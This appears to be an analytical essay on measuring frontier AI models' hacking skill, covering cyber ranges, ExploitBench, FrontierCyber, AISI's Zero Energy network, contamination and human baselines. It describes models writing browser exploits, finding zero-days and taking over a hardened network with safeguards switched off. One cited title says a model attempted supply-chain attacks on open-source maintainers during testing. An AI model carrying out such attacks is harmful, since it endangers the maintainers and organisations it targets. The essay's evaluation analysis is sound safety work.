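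In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in May. Epoch AI explains that the earlier version was internal, and that Anthropic gave only the newer, much stronger version, from April, to the outside organisations it had selected.

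Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions had the same true success rate, a difference of three or more completions would turn up about a quarter of the time. The comparison also exaggerates the change in skill, because a small change in reliability at each step has a large effect on the chance of completing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would complete the range 30% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 98.4% would raise the completion rate to 60%. The steps are not really equal, but the calculation shows that a model could double its completion rate by making fewer mistakes, without being able to do anything new.

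AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of a real improvement. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the early version of Mythos Preview never completed the attack, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. The earlier failures show another difficulty with chained tests. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its score of zero did not measure its skill with industrial systems.

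Both ranges are also easier than a well-run real network. Nobody defends them, and an attacker who sets off an alarm faces no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI has since turned to hardened networks with no deliberately planted entry point.

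### ExploitBench and published solutions

After a contest, players and organisers usually publish their solutions, which may then end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators call this contamination. Zhang and colleagues chose recent challenges partly for this reason, and nearly all the tasks that models solved in their study were newer than the models' training data. This protection weakens as developers train new models on newer text.

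Contamination is a particular problem for tests built on real flaws, because security researchers discuss those flaws in detail. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent receives the flawed source code, a short description and the patch, which shows how the developers fixed the flaw, and must write a working exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits such an exploit against the version of V8 in use.

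ExploitBench has 16 flags instead of one, arranged as a ladder. An agent first has to run the flawed code, then trigger the flaw, then gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain attacks. It then has to reach memory outside the sandbox and finally run code of its own choosing. At the higher stages, the checker sets a random challenge each time, such as reading back a number the checker has just hidden in memory.

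The table covers five of the nine models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in May 2026. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the best run counted.

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Reached memory outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
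| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that counted only the last column would have given GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5 the same score. The ladder also shows the stage at which each model stops. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs did not cluster at the limit of 300 turns (one turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool). They take this as a sign that the weaker models lacked the reasoning for the next stage rather than running out of turns. If so, Mythos Preview had greater depth than the other models, although the table has no results for human experts.

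By September 2026, ExploitBench could no longer distinguish the best model from a better one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score gives partial credit for lower stages and counts the best of five attempts, so 78.5% does not mean that Sol exploited 78.5% of the flaws. But to score 100%, Astra must have run its own code at least once on each of the 41 tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, it did this even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

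OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, catalogued in 2023. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its code. An old copy of V8 contains many flaws that developers found and fixed later, so a model that remembers one good exploit may be able to use it on several tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding calls the feat impressive but weaker evidence that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem.

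ExploitBench's random challenges prevent cruder copying. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it. But the challenges cannot stop a model from recalling a method. Lee and Brumley point out that human researchers also build on techniques they have read about. Such recall is a normal part of expertise, but it won't help much with a flaw unlike any in the literature.

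To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, all made public after Astra's training data cutoff. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI says Sol's score rises to 11.5% when it hits fewer limits on the length of a run.

Contamination may explain only part of the fall from 100% to 39%. The rebuilt test requires exploits to work in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8, and some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. The scoring also seems stricter. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the figure cannot be a count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. It is presumably an average over repeated attempts, whereas the original score took the best of five. OpenAI has not published a comparison that changes only the age of the flaws, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the original score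 came from memory.

The rebuilt test separates the two models much better. Astra's score is more than three times Sol's even with the looser limits, while on the original test Astra led by about a quarter. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the rebuilt test and used them in its exploits. This might show skill beyond what the planted or published solution requires, but the score doesn't reflect it, because an exploit that uses a new flaw earns no more than the expected one.

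A test can saturate even when its material is new. SRE-Bench measures how well a model can work out what a compiled program does, using 19 programs that its makers wrote privately. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. Memory of published solutions cannot easily explain those scores. But people wrote the programs and know the answers, so SRE-Bench has the same ceiling as Cybench.

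### Learning more from a saturated test

When several models solve every task, their transcripts, which record their reasoning, messages and tool use, may still distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutes, examines whether such transcripts reveal ability.

The researchers used older results to simulate a saturated test. For each half-year, the test consisted of the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. The researchers then used newer models' correct solutions to these tasks to try to predict how well those models would do on harder ones. The tasks covered science, mathematics, coding and computer security, and the security tasks came from Cybench and a similar collection.

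A language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. Predictions based on these comparisons had an error 5.3 times smaller than simply guessing that each new model was as good as the average older one. Scoring transcripts one by one, or using features such as their length, did not reliably beat that guess. So two correct solutions to an easy task can differ in ways that predict success on a hard one, but the difference shows up mainly when the solutions are compared directly.

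The method has failed on new kinds of models. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. The method also depends on having the full record of a model's work. On the security tasks, hiding either the reasoning or the tool use nearly quadrupled the error, and companies often keep their models' reasoning private. OpenAI also reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than Sol, which leaves less to judge.

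Even a perfect version of this method would not overcome the tests' upper limit, because it ranks models against other models and the researchers calibrated it on harder tasks that also had known answers. To compare a model with people, someone who knows how experts work has to read the transcripts.

Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, did this for Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench. The Decoder quotes him as judging that, overall, the model works like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, which would make its results parallelized expertise. But two of the runs surprised him. In one, the model carried out an exploit using a method that he and another researcher had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. In the other, it reproduced a flaw, CVE-2024-0519, that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year.

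In reproducing that flaw, the model went beyond what a particular group of experts had managed, which no contest score could have shown. But when Google patched the flaw in January 2024, it said it knew of reports that an exploit already existed, so someone had apparently worked it out before the model did.

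## Tests on hardened networks and real systems

A capture-the-flag test has a ceiling because somebody planted the flaw and knows the solution. Evaluators can remove that ceiling by planting no flaws and giving the model a fixed goal on a real system or on a network they have built and hardened against attack. A model that reaches the goal has found a route that the designers did not put there on purpose.

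The simplest test on real systems is to let a model search for flaws in popular software. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces a benchmark of the same name, finding flaws this way is strong evidence of ability but a poor measure of it. The results depend on which software the model searches, when it searches, what tools it has and how lucky it is. Once a flaw is public, evaluators can no longer use it to test whether another model can discover flaws. A flaw may also be useless for an attack, because the faulty code may not run in normal use or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

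### How FrontierCyber works

Each FrontierCyber challenge consists of an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, such as a physical phone, a router, a database or a web browser, with its normal defences in place where the setup allows. The objective is what the attacker must achieve, such as reading the phone's contacts or running code on a server. The configuration fixes where the model starts, what tools, passwords and information it has, and how much time or how many tokens it may use. All three are the same for every model. The model can take any route to the objective, but only reaching it reveals a hidden flag, which lets a computer check for success.

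Irregular also leaves markers in the environment to record partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. The phone's browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the reasoning of a model with only browser access, the model has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, which the model has to turn into working exploits. Irregular labels these challenges separately because they don't test whether a model can discover flaws. A model's total of solved challenges is therefore not a count of zero-days.

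### Difficulty without a known solution

Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge is because, unlike the designer of a planted challenge, it doesn't know the solution in advance. Before any model runs, the company scores each challenge on features such as the programming language, how readable the code is, how closely other researchers have examined it, how many steps an attack would probably take and how strong the protections are. The score places the challenge in one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

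After the runs, automated checks and human experts examine the routes the models took. Irregular then compares the skills those routes needed with the skills it predicted. If no model makes progress on a challenge, Irregular has little to compare, so its predictions for the hardest challenges are the least tested.

Predictions of difficulty can be wrong because an open challenge is only as hard as its easiest route, which the evaluator does not know. One overlooked mistake could make even a large, heavily examined database easy to attack. Irregular therefore judges a model by its results across the whole collection of challenges rather than on any single one.

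Difficulty also changes over time. A researcher may publish a flaw that later models can then recall instead of discovering, or an update may close the only way in. Irregular therefore defines dated snapshots, each with its own challenges, software versions and scoring rules. It compares models only if they run on the same snapshot at the same time, because a snapshot may become easier as some of its flaws become public.

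### GPT-6 Astra's results

In September 2026, Irregular compared two OpenAI models on the same snapshot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table gives their success rates in each band.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
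| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions did not match these models' results. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, and features that slow people down, such as unreadable code, may affect models less. Either way, solving a challenge labelled Hard is not much better evidence of deep skill than solving one labelled Medium.

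Sol's failure to solve any Elite challenges should also be interpreted cautiously, because that band can't have had many. Sol solved 34 challenges in the other three bands at success rates of 14% to 17%, so those bands must have had at least about 200 challenges, leaving at most about 26 in the Elite band. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 26 challenges would fail all of them about one time in 15.

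Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed. One, in a widely used open-source database, let Astra run its own code on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so this exploit alone would not take over an ordinary browser. A third, on an up-to-date phone, let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Nobody had planted these flaws, so there was no designer's solution for Astra to retrace. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

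### Zero Energy

AISI instead built its own target, Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI developed its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's computer security agency, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route.

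Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that blocks suspicious activity. The models start without login details for the company's network. AISI gave them the goal of gaining administrator control of the research section and no further guidance.

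Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

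An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's risk scale.

AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. The success rate can therefore no longer show which model is better. Time and cost still differ, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing well under half as much of each as GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's advantage on this network was speed and cost, though it could be different on a harder network. An open-path test can still saturate, even though no author's solution limits it.

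### What "original research" means

AISI describes the Astra models' work as original, experimental security research. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different machines. They also built new tools and repaired existing ones. According to Zorz, the work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen models behave like this in its earlier ranges.

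This is good evidence that the models were not simply running through a list of known attacks, since recall alone would probably not have been enough and they had no internet access to look anything up. But "original" here describes how the models worked, and a good human security researcher works in the same way. AISI's description fits both a technique that any expert would have devised after a week with the same network and one that no expert would have thought of.

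Part of the contrast with earlier ranges may also come from how the ranges were designed. In The Last Ones, a model could succeed by finding and following the weaknesses that AISI had arranged. It had less need to do its own research, so the lack of such research there does not prove that older models were incapable of it. Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy is better evidence that something had changed.

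### How hard was the network?

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse some requests for help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Switching them off was right for measuring skill, though, because testers can't judge a model's ability from a refusal.

Other limits affect how difficult the attack was. The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because they worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a small network gives an attacker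 fewer ways in but also less to search.

The lack of defenders matters especially because avoiding detection may be where the Astra models have improved least. In a separate set of short tests run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. It scored 100% on the parts about attacking networks and exploiting flaws.

AISI also misconfigured a router when setting up the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. The models still had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The result is therefore evidence that they can take over a hardened network from within, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

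As the mistake illustrates, evaluators who plant no easy route in an open-path test may still leave one by accident, and they may not notice until a model uses it. AISI believes Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much.

These limits help explain why AISI's results differ from Irregular's. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, while in AISI's it defeated a hardened network every time it finished a run. Zero Energy had many strong protections, but it was not fully hardened because some features were off, it had no defenders, and a router let intruders past the outer machines. The NCSC warns that the result does not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But the agency thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models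 could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. A model that solves the range every time may also be able to solve a much harder one.

### More attempts or more skill?

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while Sol failed in all of its runs. If Sol also had 12 runs, the number of attempts can't explain the difference, and the gap is too large to be luck. Twelve successes in a row are unlikely if a model's true success rate is below about 78%, and 12 failures in a row are unlikely if it is above about 22%. Because every GPT-6.2 Astra run succeeded, AISI also didn't have to pick its successes out of hundreds of failures.

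Sol might still have succeeded eventually, since AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting could have helped it. If a larger budget alone had been enough, the Astra models' lead would be in efficiency, not depth.

Slightly better reliability at each step could account for a large jump in completed runs here, as it could on The Last Ones. A record of where Sol's runs stopped would help test this. If they stopped at many different points, Sol was probably just less reliable, but if they all stopped at the same obstacle, it probably lacked a skill that the Astra models had.

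On FrontierCyber, the gain between generations is weaker evidence of greater skill, because repeated attempts might explain much of it. If Sol made one attempt at each challenge, with the same 15% chance on all of them, three attempts at each would have raised its total from 34 to about 87, slightly more than Astra's 86. Repeated attempts help most under this assumption. If Sol could always solve the same 34 challenges and never the other 192, extra attempts would have added nothing. The real effect is probably between these extremes, and Irregular could measure it by running Sol many more times on the challenges that only Astra solved. Astra's successful runs were also substantially cheaper than Sol's at the same price per token, which suggests that Astra did not solve more challenges by searching longer.

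A single run can also contain a lot of trial and error. A budget of 73 million tokens leaves room for many failed experiments, and on Zero Energy the models could tell from the network whether each attempt had worked. Nobody responded to the failures, so they used up only time and tokens. Irregular says that FrontierCyber could give failures greater consequences by requiring models to reach the objective without setting off particular alarms.

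The improvement from Sol to the Astra models is strong evidence that more attempts alone don't explain success, but it does not show that the Astra models surpass a good human team.

### The missing human comparison

When a capture-the-flag test has a published solution, success proves that the model did something a person could do. Success on an open-path test doesn't show whether a person could have done the same. If nobody else has tried to reach the goal, the model's success could reflect either ordinary expertise or superhuman skill.

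Some news coverage of Zero Energy came close to inventing a human baseline by contrasting the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours the model took to complete it. Thesis9 objects that this compares building a test with passing it. The time it takes to build a test doesn't show how long a human expert would take to pass it.

The expert review of Zero Energy's design is not a human baseline either. The reviewers examined how the network was meant to work and did not spend days attacking the finished version, so they could easily have approved a sound design without finding the route the models found.

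Real systems offer a slightly better comparison, because outside researchers have already had a chance to examine them. Many capable people could have found a flaw that survived several releases of a popular database, but few of them may have looked at that part of the code, and fewer still with the same objective. A finding by AISI is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, and AISI reports that they found a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Perhaps the staff would also have found it in a two-week search without the models.

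Even a rough estimate of human effort makes a result much easier to interpret. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) calculates that one success by Mythos Preview on The Last Ones cost about $2,900 to $3,500. At $125 to $190 an hour, a human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625 if the work took 14 hours. With the longer estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model.

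Zero Energy has no such estimate, but at Bowley's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay for about one hour of an expert's work. Nobody is likely to research and carry out an attack on an unfamiliar hardened network in an hour. So if experts can solve the range at all, the model almost certainly does it for far less money, which is what we would expect from parallelized expertise.

AISI could test whether experts can solve it by hiring several experienced teams and giving them several weeks, with the same starting access as the Astra models and no defenders. One success would show that people can do what the models did. If every team failed, superhuman skill would be much more plausible, though a better team, or one with more time, might still succeed.

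## Timed comparisons with human experts

Evaluators can make the human comparison that Zero Energy lacks by paying qualified people to attempt the same tasks as the model. The strength of this baseline depends on who those people are, how many take part, and what pay, tools and time they get. A model can look superhuman because the people it beat were inexperienced, were rushed, or got one attempt while the model got ten.

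### Making an expert baseline

METR has probably timed more people on AI tests than anyone else. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people in METR's original study were paid extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours.

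The people METR timed are competent professionals, a lower standard than the best in the field. They also come to each task without any background, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer and thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need. Because of the eight-hour limit, the comparisons don't show what the same people could do in a month. A bonus for speed may also encourage people to abandon a task they would eventually have finished.

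Averaging only the successful times causes an error in the other direction. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after six, the recorded time is two hours, which clearly understates the task's difficulty for most of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised METR's estimates of the task length that models can handle by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would have a larger effect, moving the estimates up or down by a factor of 2.3.

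A small project by Peters, a software engineer, suggests how much the choice of human experts can change a result. Peters applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take humans six minutes. METR's figure for software tasks was about an hour. Peters thinks a large part of the gap may come from the baseline, because the hacking times were anchored to the first solve times of elite contest teams, who are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired. The evidence is rough, since Peters estimated most of the times with help from an AI model. But if an elite team needs six minutes for a task that takes an ordinary professional an hour, the same model would score either six minutes or an hour, depending on whose time is used.

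Even with reliable data on skilled experts, evaluators still have to choose which human score to compare the model with. Suppose five experts separately attempt the same ten tasks and solve five, four, four, four and three of them, with nine of the tasks solved by at least one expert. A model that solves six beats the average expert and the best expert but falls well short of the group. Evaluators could report any of these three comparisons as their main result, but only the comparison with the group matters for superhuman skill. Even that comparison is too lenient, because five experts working together might also solve the tenth task.

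### Ten attempts against one

Repeated attempts can make a model appear more skilled than people when it isn't. In the table, each attempt by a person or the first model has a 20% chance of solving a task, so the two are equally skilled. The second model is half as good, with a 10% chance per attempt.

| Comparison | Tasks the model solves | Tasks people solve |
|---|---|---|
| First model once, one expert once | 20% | 20% |
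| First model ten times, one expert once | 89% | 20% |
| Second model ten times, one expert once | 65% | 20% |
| First model ten times, ten experts once each | 89% | 89% |

An evaluator who reported only the third row would conclude that the worse model was more than three times as good as an expert. The last row corrects this error by giving both sides ten attempts. In practice, ten different experts would probably do better than ten copies of an equally good model, because the experts' gaps in knowledge overlap less.

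The same thing happens on tasks with a continuous score. If a model and an expert are equally good, the best of the model's ten attempts beats the expert's single attempt ten times out of eleven.

Money is a more useful measure for matching budgets than the number of attempts when a person's attempt lasts a week and a model's lasts twenty minutes. METR (2026) proposed plotting the progress that people and agents make on a problem against what each has spent, including wages, tokens and the computers used for experiments. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two curves cross, meaning that people and agents make the same progress for the same money.

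METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By March 2026, contributors had reduced the training time to under 86 seconds. METR estimated from interviews with two of them that each further 1% reduction costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then ran six agents on the problem. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the final versions again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all six agents, the expenditure horizon, above which people were better value, ranged from nothing to about $3,000.

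The agents would have beaten the experts in a test that stopped at $1,000 but lost to them in one that ran to $20,000. According to METR, this is because agents find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and cheaply, so running an agent again for another $1,000 adds little and doesn't keep it ahead.

Comparing agents and people at one matched time budget shows which is more efficient at that budget, but not which is more skilled. If an agent had superhuman skill, its performance curve would stay above the human curve no matter how much time the people spent.

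### Time horizons

METR uses its human times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in expert working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works.

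Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 50% horizons in early 2026 as about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Opus 4.6. An early version of Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers longer estimates unreliable with that set of tasks. The longest estimates were already fragile. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

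In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR's staff thought that none of the AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

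For hacking, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% threshold and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above that trend. AISI could not estimate either model's horizon precisely, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

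The growth in horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times are all off by the same factor, every model's horizon is off by the same factor too, and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change it, as could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

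### Does length measure depth?

METR does not count work as a long task if it obviously divides into independent short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A real long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that a model can sustain a long piece of connected work, which many copies making short attempts could not do.

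A long time horizon is much weaker evidence of depth. Reconciling a large company's accounts might take an accountant a week without any step being difficult, while only a few specialists might be able to solve a mathematics problem that takes an hour. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length measured difficulty well, it would have done about equally well on all these tasks.

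Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to measure directly how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

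Horizons can also grow just because models become more reliable, as can completion rates on The Last Ones. If a model has a 94.4% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work without a fatal mistake, its horizon is 12 hours, and raising that chance to 97.2% doubles the horizon. Real models seem to learn new kinds of steps as well, but the horizon combines both improvements in one number.

METR defines a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it. Where nobody METR hired succeeded, METR estimated the time, which still assumes that someone could do the task. A horizon of a month would therefore mean that a model can do what a professional does in a month, but it could not show that the model can do something no professional can.

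### Speed on a long puzzle

GPT-5.5 solved AISI's reverse-engineering puzzle in ten minutes. The expert estimate for a human was 12 hours, which gives a ratio of 72 to 1. This is probably the most impressive single figure in AISI's tests of that generation of models, but the evidence for the human time is weak. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and it has few measured times for its longest tasks. If a human expert actually needed four hours, the ratio would be 24 to 1.

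The ratio would still be large, so the model was certainly fast. METR says one reason agents are often fast is that they take fewer actions than people do. They can write a program in one go where a person writes it in stages, and they need to look up less. This helps especially in reverse engineering, because much of an expert's 12 hours goes into reading unfamiliar code and working out what each part does. None of that requires the model to notice anything the expert would have missed, and the 12-hour estimate assumes that the expert eventually succeeds.

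Older results show that a speed ratio has little to do with skill. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) compared people with CAI, a hacking agent that several of the researchers develop at Alias Robotics, on 54 capture-the-flag challenges. CAI was 774 times faster than people at reverse engineering and 938 times faster at forensics, but it was slower at exploiting memory flaws and took about twice as long at cryptography.

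| Difficulty | CAI's total time | People's total time | CAI's speed relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 minutes | 9 days 21 hours | 799 times |
| Easy | 7 hours 21 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes | 0.98 times |
| Medium | 8 hours 17 minutes | 4 days 2 hours | 11.9 times |
| Hard | 10 hours 32 minutes | 9 hours 36 minutes | 0.91 times |
| Insane | 4 hours 47 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes | 0.65 times |

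CAI's enormous lead comes almost entirely from challenges that anyone in the field could do. On the two hardest levels, people were faster.

The human times also look wrong. People apparently spent nearly ten days on the very easy challenges and three hours on the "insane" ones. Even if all 54 challenges had been very easy, ten days would allow more than four hours for each. The most likely explanation is that the clock kept running while people slept, worked on something else or had not yet opened the challenge. In that case, 799 largely measures how long people waited, and a comparison with such times can make almost any machine look superhuman.

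Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that matching experts at thousands of times their speed "still produces human-equivalent reasoning". They argue that surpassing people takes strategic reasoning, so they added a component to their agent that uses game theory to calculate good moves for an attacker and a defender. With it, the agent's success rate in 44 test attacks rose from 20% to 42.9%, and the agent beat ordinary agents by two to one. They describe the result as reasoning that exceeds humans', but the opponents in those contests were other AI agents, so the result is not evidence that the agent reasons better than people.

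### Contests against human teams

A live contest avoids some of these faults. Everyone starts at the same time and has the same deadline, nobody has seen the challenges before, and the human entrants want to win. CAI entered several contests in 2025. It came 6th of more than 1,200 teams in an industrial systems contest run by the security company Dragos, and 21st of 635 in the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point's Pointer Overflow. Its highest position in Cyber Apocalypse, which had 8,129 teams, was 22nd. It finished first among the AI teams in the "AI vs Human" contest on the training site Hack The Box, and won the $50,000 prize at Neurogrid with 41 of 45 flags.

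CAI's sixth place out of 1,200 put it in the top 0.5%, a strong result for an agent of that period. But large open contests attract many beginners and hobbyists, so a high percentile is easier to reach than it sounds. The five teams that finished above CAI are a more informative comparison, because they show that the best people were still ahead, at least on those challenges in the time allowed.

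Even if a newer agent finished first, the ceiling on capture-the-flag tests would still apply, since the organisers know every solution. Contest scoring also rewards speed, because teams have only a few days and must choose which challenges to skip. An agent can work on all the challenges at once, while a team of five has to take them in turn. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI solved challenges 37% faster than elite teams, the sort of lead that parallel work would produce. To learn about skill, an organiser could keep the contest open for a month after awarding the prizes, then record which challenges the agent had solved and no human team had.

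### TasteVal

The most careful comparison of this kind, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tries to measure part of what AI researchers call taste, the judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research problems in areas such as selecting training data, fine-tuning existing models and modelling human preferences. They keep the details private so that models cannot learn the answers.

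The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The Coder is always Opus 4.8 and is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Every Researcher has the same single GPU for 40 hours of computing time, within an overall limit of 120 hours. A person therefore loses very little by typing slowly or programming badly, and a model gains nothing by coding quickly.

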